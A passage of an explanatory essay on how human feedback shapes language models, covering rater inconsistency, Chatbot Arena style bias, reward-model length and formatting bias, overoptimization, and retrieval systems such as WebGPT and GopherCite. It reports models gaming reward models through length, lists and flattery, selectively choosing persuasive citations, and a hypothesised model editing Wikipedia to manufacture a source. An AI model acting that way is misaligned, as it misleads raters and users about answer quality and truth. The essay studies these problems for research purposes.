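Establishing this would take evidence that raters favor answers containing the words, and that raters from those regions favor them more than other people do. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the first point. It compiled 32 overused words from earlier research and found experimentally that human evaluators favored them. But it doesn't settle whether they did so because of who they are or because of the task. People choosing quickly between two similar texts may take an elaborate word as a sign of quality wherever they live. The study also raises age as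 a possible factor, since models may be spreading the vocabulary of younger people.

If raters preferred answers with "delve" by only 52 to 48, training at β = 0.1 would more than double the frequency of such answers, as long as they were still rare. ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" therefore doesn't imply that the word was especially popular in any rater's home country.

Testing whether raters prefer "delve" has become harder. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) also considers RLHF a plausible source of the overuse, but it finds signs that evaluators treat "delve" differently from other overused words, and it notes that some of the public already associates such words with AI. An evaluator who rejects "delve" today may do so because it suggests AI writing, so the choice is weak evidence of what raters liked in 2022. The regional explanation remains possible but unproven.

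### What people say they want and what they reward

Raters also bring habits that their nationality doesn't capture. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what PRISM participants said they valued with how they scored 29,347 opening answers. It uses a program to measure seven qualities from the survey in the text of the answers, along with five features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length, lists and the language of refusals.

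Length had the strongest association with the scores. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100 on average, even though the models were told to be brief. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, lists with 1.9 more, and refusal language with 2.1 fewer. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation. Adding measures of the seven surveyed qualities raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%.

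People who called a quality important did not, on average, give more weight to the program's measure of it. This may be because the measures were crude, rather than because people don't know what they want. The one for factual content, for example, counted numbers and capitalized words. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured each model by how strong *other* participants had found it on a given quality. People who prioritized a quality did give higher scores to models that others had found strong on it.

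Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. A developer deciding how long answers should be would probably learn more from asking people about length than from asking how much they value helpfulness.

### When one person gives two answers

Different scores from two raters may reflect different values, but a single rater can also score the same thing differently on different occasions. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 683 pairs of PRISM ratings in which the same person had rated nearly identical material. In 136 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, got the same greeting in reply, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is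 a good role model.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference but had to move the slider somewhere. They classified another 14 as preferences people constructed on the spot, depending on what they happened to consider. For instance, the Kanye West reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

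Some of these cases may have a less worrying explanation. Participants rated each opening answer next to up to three others, and the same greeting might deserve a high score beside a garbled reply and a low one beside a friendlier greeting. Someone who used the slider to rank the answers on the screen could therefore give the greeting three different scores and still be consistent.

In a different dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 but rated a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. Excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so averaging across raters did not cancel out the inconsistency.

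The consistent raters weren't necessarily right. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so selecting for consistency may partly select for strictness. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't remove it by hiring different kinds of people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering for consistency would produce a better reward model.

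### Three psychiatrists

Experts may disagree with one another, even though they should have firmer opinions than people recruited online. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session with practice ratings, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

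Only about 27% of the variation in the psychiatrists' ratings reflected differences between the answers. They agreed least on whether an answer made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this quality and told the researchers that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought an answer only had to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the second gave a 4.

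Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores produces a standard that none of the experts holds. Training the psychiatrists more wouldn't necessarily help, because both had understood the question and disagreed about what an AI should do. The experts also disagreed more on answers about suicidal thoughts than on answers about attention-deficit disorder, though by only 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

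The low agreement overstates the problem for RLHF in one respect. The statistic counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but standard reward models learn from pairs of answers, and a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer in every pair. The experiment did not include such comparisons. The harm ratings are also unclear, because the methods section describes 5 as the best score on every scale, while the results treat higher harm scores as meaning more harm. The strictest psychiatrist averaged more than 4.7 on those scales, which could mean that this psychiatrist considered the answers either the most dangerous or the safest. With only three raters, such details considerably affect the interpretation.

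### Representative panels

A representative panel of raters would correct some of the narrowness of contractor pools, and the PRISM experiments suggest that larger, mixed groups usually make better choices for everyone. But representation alone doesn't solve the problem of using a single score. Even if the raters in the Pell Grant example matched the chatbot's users perfectly, the model would still stop mentioning the grant.

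Panels are also expensive, and some researchers use language models to simulate them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by having GPT-4o play each of several hundred PRISM participants, using that person's profile. The simulated raters' average for each of four models was very close to the human average. But after reading a participant's conversations with all four, GPT-4o identified that person's favorite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. A simulated panel could therefore reproduce the overall ranking but lose much of the disagreement that a panel is supposed to reveal.

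### Models for groups and individuals

Another remedy is to stop averaging and train models for particular groups or people. For the main PRISM-X experiment, 530 participants from 52 countries returned two years after giving their original ratings. Each talked with four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The first was Meta's standard model, and the second had a written description of the participant in its prompt. The third was trained further on ratings from all PRISM participants, and the fourth also learned a small set of numbers representing each person's tastes.

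| Version | Favorite after the first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with individual tastes | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings, and individual training added only about 1.5 points. Both further-trained versions wrote longer answers, and length accounted for much of the pooled version's advantage. They also flattered people more and behaved more like a friend. Participants rewarded this, but it may not be good for them in the long run.

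Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they liked long answers, but about six conversations per person were too few to estimate any one person's taste accurately. Their basic pooled model predicted correctly 65.8% of the time which of two answers a participant would score higher. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 points, while a better pooled model raised it by 1.11. The small gain from personal information doesn't mean that everyone wants the same thing. The raters' own inconsistency also limits any method's accuracy. In PRISM-X, the model a person scored highest was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time.

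Group models are also limited because demographic categories are a poor guide to individuals. Adding demographic information and experience with AI to Chen and colleagues' model made its predictions slightly worse. A separate model makes most sense when a known difference changes what people need, as income does for Pell Grants. Questions of fact are the weakest case for one, because the Meta study of sycophancy found that models given a user's profile were more likely to endorse that user's mistakes.

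### Measuring disagreement before averaging it

Better measurement would cost less than training many models. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters a few items twice, or in different words, to see which votes are stable. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before they start, and that developers report agreement separately for each quality. Developers could then average the scores where experts agree and send the most disputed cases to a person for review.

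A reward model can also represent disagreement directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and withheld which criterion each rater had used. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32% of the time when it used the average of its predicted range, but only 13% when it used the bottom. This version was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

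These figures describe the reward models' choices, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on them. Using the bottom of the range favors answers that nobody strongly objects to. That is sensible for dangerous requests, but on other subjects it could push a model toward bland answers and away from information that only a minority needs.

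## Chatbot Arena: how length, lists and style win votes

PRISM's participants gave longer answers higher scores, and visitors to Chatbot Arena also tend to vote for longer answers. The site has published enough of its votes to estimate how much length and layout influence them, and other researchers have tested what happens when a reward model learns the same preferences.

### How the site ranks models

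Chatbot Arena opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described the site in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), when it had collected about 240,000 votes. The group behind it was called LMSYS, then LMArena, and is now called Arena.

A simple count of wins would favor models that faced weak opponents, so the site fits a Bradley-Terry model, which here scores each language model instead of each answer. A model that scores 100 points higher than another on the site's scale beats it about 64% of the time.

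In 2024 the site added "style control", which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the same regression:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + Σ (coefficient × style difference)

The style features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature's difference between answers A and B is expressed as (A − B) / (A + B), then normalized further. Before that last step, a 20-token gap counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

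| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on Chatbot Arena's scale. An answer that is one standard deviation higher in its use of lists wins less than 51% of the time. The estimated effect of lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long.

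These effects are small for a single vote but large enough to reorder models whose scores are close.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Layout controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On the site's harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS also writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the model stayed sixth in the overall table.

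The site later extended the method to emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to classify each answer's tone. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them.

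These estimates are all observational. A model that explains its reasoning may write longer answers and also get more of them right, and the regression would then attribute some of its skill to length. Style control estimates what the ranking would be if length and layout had no effect on votes, which is not necessarily a ranking by quality.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In the announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Meta said an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Arena. That score put the experimental version in second place, but Meta released a different version.

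According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), testers soon noticed that Maverick did worse elsewhere than its Arena rank suggested. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

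Style control had moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and layout, as the site measured them, explain little of the fall to 32nd. The customization may have won votes through tone and emojis, since the experimental version also lost places under the later method that accounted for them. It may also have won votes by making the answers better. The ranks exaggerate the difference, because many models had almost the same score.

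Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on unfinished software at the services running the model. His denial did not address whether Meta had tuned the model to voters' tastes, which a developer can do without seeing any test questions.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and the site's reply

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site's rules favored a few large companies, based on an analysis of 2 million contests among 243 models. The paper discloses that most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models.

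"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. The site let companies try several variants and publish only the score of the one they released. If a company enters 27 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the top scorer will look about 20 points better than it is, on average.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts this bonus at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it vanishes as new votes come in. It says a much larger boost of 100 points or more came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. It adds that LMArena's testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company.

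LMArena is right that a lead due to luck shrinks as new votes come in. But variants also differ in style, and a company that releases the highest-scoring of 27 variants has selected for whatever voters like, an advantage that will persist in new votes. LMArena sees this as a service that helps companies find their best models. That is true to the extent that votes measure quality, which is in doubt.

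The other main complaint was about unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they trained a model on different data mixtures, increasing the share of Arena data from 0 to 70% raised its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model, so the result does not show an equal gain with human voters.

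Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every variant's score and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. In its reply, LMArena agreed to neither, but it promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if more than 10 variants had been in testing at once, it would label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

### How much of the reward is length

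In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer answers. They trained Llama 7B models on three sets of preferences: human votes on answers to open-ended questions, upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and comparisons generated by a language model. They then grouped answers by length and checked how much the reward had risen within each group.

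| Source of preferences | Average length in tokens | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate after ordinary RLHF | Win rate after rewarding length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Generated comparisons | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

With the human votes, almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer responses. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Training with the formula worked about as well as training with the reward model, as shown in the last two columns, which give how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

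OpenAI models judged this comparison in place of people, and they may favor longer answers themselves. But length alone didn't decide their choices. In the human-votes setting, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to lengthen them by being more descriptive.

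They also tried to break the link between reward and length. When they balanced the human votes so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, so it had apparently learned little from those votes besides a preference for length. Another change to the reward model's training halved the correlation with length without reducing accuracy, but no remedy worked in all three settings.

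### A few hundred comparisons are enough

It is even easier to teach a reward model to prefer certain formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every answer containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. When they tested it on pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, it preferred the version with a list 51% of the time and the version with bold text 57.5%.

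They then added a small number of comparisons in which the formatted version always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, or roughly 500 comparisons, the preference for lists rose to 77.5% and the preference for bold text to 88%. Even 0.14% was enough to raise the preference for lists to 71.5%. So few comparisons are enough because the two answers in each added pair differ only in formatting, which leaves the reward model nothing else to learn from them.

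The researchers did not repeat this with emojis. In the existing datasets they examined, GPT-4 favored answers with emojis and links, but people did not. Both favored longer answers and those with bold text, lists or exclamation marks, though GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. Replacing human raters with AI judges may therefore lead a model to format its answers more heavily.

Language models trained with the biased reward models used lists and bold text more often. The effect was stronger when a model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed batch. Adding a list is much easier than improving an argument, so a model that can experiment learns to add lists sooner.

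### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before it stops being useful. This required a great many judgments, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the small and gold models.

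At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the small model's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- picking the best of n answers: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b how quickly the improvement wears off. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β already stands for the penalty weight.)

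For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 would raise d to about 3.2 and lower the gold score by a third from its peak. The researchers fit their first formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

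Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A KL penalty gave no better gold score than stopping early at the same distance from the starting model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods, and found that correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

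The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment itself predicted what raters would like, so the fall in its score doesn't account for the raters' own errors. If raters overvalue length, the gold model probably scores long answers too highly as well, and real quality could start to fall well before the gold score does.

### Does preference training make replies short?

Most of the evidence suggests that preference training favors longer answers. This contradicts, at least about length, the common complaint that it favors short, helpful-sounding replies over thorough ones. In the Arena votes that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues analyzed, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Answers also got longer in all three of Singhal and colleagues' settings. The exceptions are some recent reward models whose developers deliberately trained them against wordiness.

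The complaint is stronger if it is about finishing too soon. Most raters judge one reply at a time, so they see a clarifying question but never the better answer it might lead to. Suppose people ask for the rules of football, and 60% of them mean soccer while 40% mean the American game. Everyone ranks the rules they wanted first, a clarifying question second, and the other game's rules last. A full answer about soccer then beats "Which football do you mean?" by 60 to 40, even though asking would eventually get everyone the right rules. If a model initially asked half the time, it would ask only about 12% of the time after training at β = 0.2.

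Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested a different way of rating replies. A simulated user responds to the model's question, the model answers, and the rating depends on whether that answer is the one the user wanted. A direct answer wins ties, to discourage needless questions. They trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Compared with ordinary ratings of the first reply, the new method improved a combined measure of correctness and coverage by 4 to 5%. In a related test, it made models about 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask.

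This shows that judging the outcome can teach a model to ask useful questions. The researchers only speculate that single-reply ratings are why commercial chatbots rarely ask. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) makes a similar argument, adding that raters may find even a wrong or wordy answer more helpful than a question.

Models can also ask too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores models on whether they work out what the user means and penalizes them for each extra exchange. K2-Think V2 succeeded fairly often but asked so many questions that its overall score was strongly negative, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did well with few. Both experiments are about short questions. The problem should be worse for sustained work such as a long programming task, where the first reply is an even weaker guide to the result, but neither experiment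 tests this.

### Information and padding

Longer answers are often better. A worked solution lets the reader check each step, and a fuller reply is more likely to cover what the reader needed. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of equal length to technical questions, about half of the reward gain remained, so the reward model had learned something besides length from the upvotes.

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If each claim in an answer has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 33% chance. A rater who doesn't check the claims sees the added detail but not the errors. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short.

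Whether extra length is padding therefore depends on what the reader would lose if it were cut. Mathematics problems allow a fairly clean test, because a model can lengthen a correct solution without changing its result. In *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), the concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the lengthened ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184. A good reward model should prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one just as often when the correct one has been lengthened.

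None of the five reward models they tested met this standard. An older one could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but usually picked the correct solution when it was longer. Several newer models were more likely to choose an incorrect solution when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward length and had apparently overcorrected.

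### Correcting the reward model

The simplest remedy is to adjust the evaluation, as the Arena does with style control. AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the answers, has a version that similarly adjusts for length. Such adjustments cover only the features somebody thought to include, so the Arena had to add emojis and tone later. Citations could be added too, since they can impress readers who never open them.

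Zhang, Xiong and colleagues corrected the reward model instead. They trained it to split its score into a part that follows formatting and a part that doesn't, then used only the second part. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%, with little change in accuracy on other comparisons. Deleting all the formatted answers also removed the preference, but this discarded 57% of the data and produced a worse reward model.

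Fein and colleagues' method doesn't require retraining the reward model. They run the model on wordy and concise versions of the same answers and average its internal activity for each. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents wordiness, and they remove the activity along that direction before the model computes a score. This narrowed the score gap between lengthened and concise solutions in all five models without significantly lowering accuracy on a standard test.

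The method also helped with hedging. Without it, the reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The method did not work well on sycophancy or on a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues think these traits are too entangled with others for a single direction to capture.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

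Removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model with a recent reward model, subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token, and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
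| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | no change | no change |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate when it had to produce an answer itself, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty had not changed the model's confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was the cause.

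Confidence probably rose because hedges make answers longer. At the strongest setting, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points, equivalent to losing a vote by about 69 to 31. Reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores, so the length penalty discourages hedging further. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, but the model may have skipped steps that had helped it recall the answer.

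Penalizing length might also encourage models to side with the user. Among 14,375 replies to Reddit posts whose writers other users had blamed, those that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

### Why a fixed set of answers misses the problem

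A correction to a reward model may work on a benchmark but fail during training. Developers usually test the corrected model on existing answers, checking that it no longer favors long ones and still picks the better ones. Training makes the language model write new answers, in which length, confidence and accuracy may be correlated differently.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed answers can rule this out, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses a reward that adds up three features, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. If the features follow a normal distribution in the starting model's answers, removing length from the reward has these effects:

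change in confidence = −Cov(length, confidence) / β

change in accuracy = −Cov(length, accuracy) / β

Both covariances come from the starting model's own answers. If its longer answers hedge more, the first covariance is negative and confidence rises. If its longer answers are more often right, the second is positive and accuracy falls. The benchmark's answers come from other sources and show neither relationship, so the same reward model, with the same benchmark score, can improve one language model and damage another.

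Testing on the starting model's answers would help, because a developer could reweight them to estimate the effects of training. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers the starting model rarely gives.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections by using the corrected reward models to pick the best of several answers. Huang and colleagues' correction had almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length across a whole benchmark, but among answers to the same prompt, the four newest reward models now preferred the shorter ones. Fein and colleagues' method still improved results with four of the five reward models.

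They recommend optimizing at least two different starting models against a corrected reward model, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough reported results to show that it removed a bias without strengthening another. The recommended test covers only those four traits, so training could still push the model toward one that nobody measured.

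## WebGPT and AI search: letting models look things up

Correcting a reward model changes which answers training favors, but it cannot supply a fact that the language model never learned. Retrieval can, by fetching documents, usually from the web, when someone asks a question, so that the model can base its answer on them. If a person's birthday appeared only once in the training text, a model working from memory will probably have to guess it, but a model given the right page can copy the date.

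Documents are also easier to update than models. An editor can correct a web page the day a fact changes, while a model keeps what it learned until its developers train it again.

Retrieval helps raters too. Suppose two answers give different birthdays for a little-known chemist. Raters who don't know the date will split about evenly, so the gap in reward is zero and training changes nothing at any β. If each answer quotes a biography, and only one quotation contains the date its answer gives, raters can see which answer matches its source even though they still don't know the birthday. They might then choose that answer by 95 to 5, a reward gap of 2.94.

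### How WebGPT used a browser

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI built an early system of this kind, *WebGPT* (2021), by teaching GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step the model read a summary that included the question and the visible part of the current page, then wrote one command. The summary was its only memory of earlier steps. The model could search Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, or quote a passage, which saved the passage with the page's title and web domain. When it stopped browsing or reached a limit of 100 actions, it wrote its answer from the question and the saved passages.

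GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so people first demonstrated them about 6,000 times. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People then compared pairs of the model's answers, and about 16,000 of these comparisons trained a reward model.

WebGPT therefore still relied on human feedback, and it learned from preferences much as InstructGPT did. It collected references mainly so that raters could judge accuracy "without engaging in a difficult and subjective process of independent research", as the paper puts it.

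The best version used the reward model without reinforcement learning. A model trained on the demonstrations answered each question 64 times, and the reward model picked one answer. Raters preferred these picks to the same model's single answers 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning to those single answers only 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and then judge what it had found with hindsight.

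Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. For a comparison with the top-voted Reddit answers, the researchers removed WebGPT's references and hired new raters with minimal instructions, who preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, because they would not expect a model trained only by imitation to beat the people it imitated. They consider the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful than the one with Reddit, partly because the model and the demonstrators wrote in a similar style and both gave references that raters could check. The Reddit answers were easier to beat, since many questions on the forum get only a few careless replies.

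On TruthfulQA, the test built around popular myths, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. GPT-3 did worse on both measures, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of search, because WebGPT had also learned from demonstrations and ratings. The grading also differed, with humans scoring WebGPT and an automatic grader scoring GPT-3. The researchers cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, which left about 3% of them blank, and counted the blank answers as true.

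### References chosen to persuade

It is easier to judge whether a passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true, but a passage can support a false claim. If three studies support a claim and seven contradict it, a model that quotes only the three will pass every check of its quotations. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training encourages this kind of selection, because it rewards the model for choosing whatever references raters will find convincing.

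WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions behind a question, which could reinforce what a user already believed. Asked whether people succeed if they dream of something and make a wish, it drew on an unreliable source and replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged caution, answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the TruthfulQA questions. WebGPT almost always tried to answer and was right more often overall, but its citations also made its mistakes look more authoritative.

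The WebGPT paper describes a more extreme possibility, in which a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. If the model stumbled on this trick, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce it. WebGPT could not do this because its commands only allowed it to search and follow links, but many current AI agents have no such restriction.

### GopherCite: quoting or declining

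Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, took a simpler approach at DeepMind. Their system, GopherCite, sent the user's question straight to Google and gave long extracts from the results to Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. The model wrote a claim followed by one quotation, and a constraint on its output guaranteed that the quotation matched the page word for word.

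Raters judged whether each claim was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred. These choices trained a reward model. Both the raters and the reward model had only the quotation, not the rest of the page, so neither could have detected whether the next paragraph contradicted the quotation.

On 115 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, raters found 80% of the best system's answers both plausible and supported. Answers and quotations chosen by people scored 83.5%. On 121 ELI5 questions, which called for longer explanations, the best system scored 67%.

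The researchers trained GopherCite always to answer, but they could also make the system decline by replacing any answer that the reward model scored below a threshold with "I don't know". When the system attempted only 70% of the questions, its scores rose to about 90% and 80%. The reward model's scores identified weak answers better than the language model's own probabilities did.

Declining questions also withholds good answers, which these percentages don't show. Out of 100 factual questions, the full system gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it attempts only 70 and gets 90% of them right, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so it avoids 13 bad answers but withholds 17 good ones. The tradeoff is better on the ELI5 questions, where declining avoids 19 bad answers and withholds 11 good ones.

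GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA show that an answer can be supported without being true. Raters called 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative, about the same as for Gopher without search (21.2%). Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A better answer would have been hard to support, because there is little text online saying that energy drinks don't make people grow wings. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, since many pages debunk the myth that they use only a tenth of it.

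Menick and colleagues point out that some true claims have no quotable source. For example, to support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to check every president's occupations.

### Error rates with and without search

The clearest way to measure how much search helps is to test the same model with and without it. OpenAI has published such results for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of its 2025 model GPT-5. The first column of results below comes from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and the second from its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

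| Test | Without browsing | With browsing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 36% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 43% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 73% |

The LongFact tests cover long answers about general concepts or particular things, and FActScore covers biographies. Search helped most with the biographies, which fits the theory that models make things up most often about facts that were rare in their training text.

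Real questions are harder. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect even with browsing, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The rates for o3, an earlier reasoning model that could also browse, were 12.7% and 22.0%. Models with web access can therefore still differ in accuracy, and much depends on how well they use what they find.

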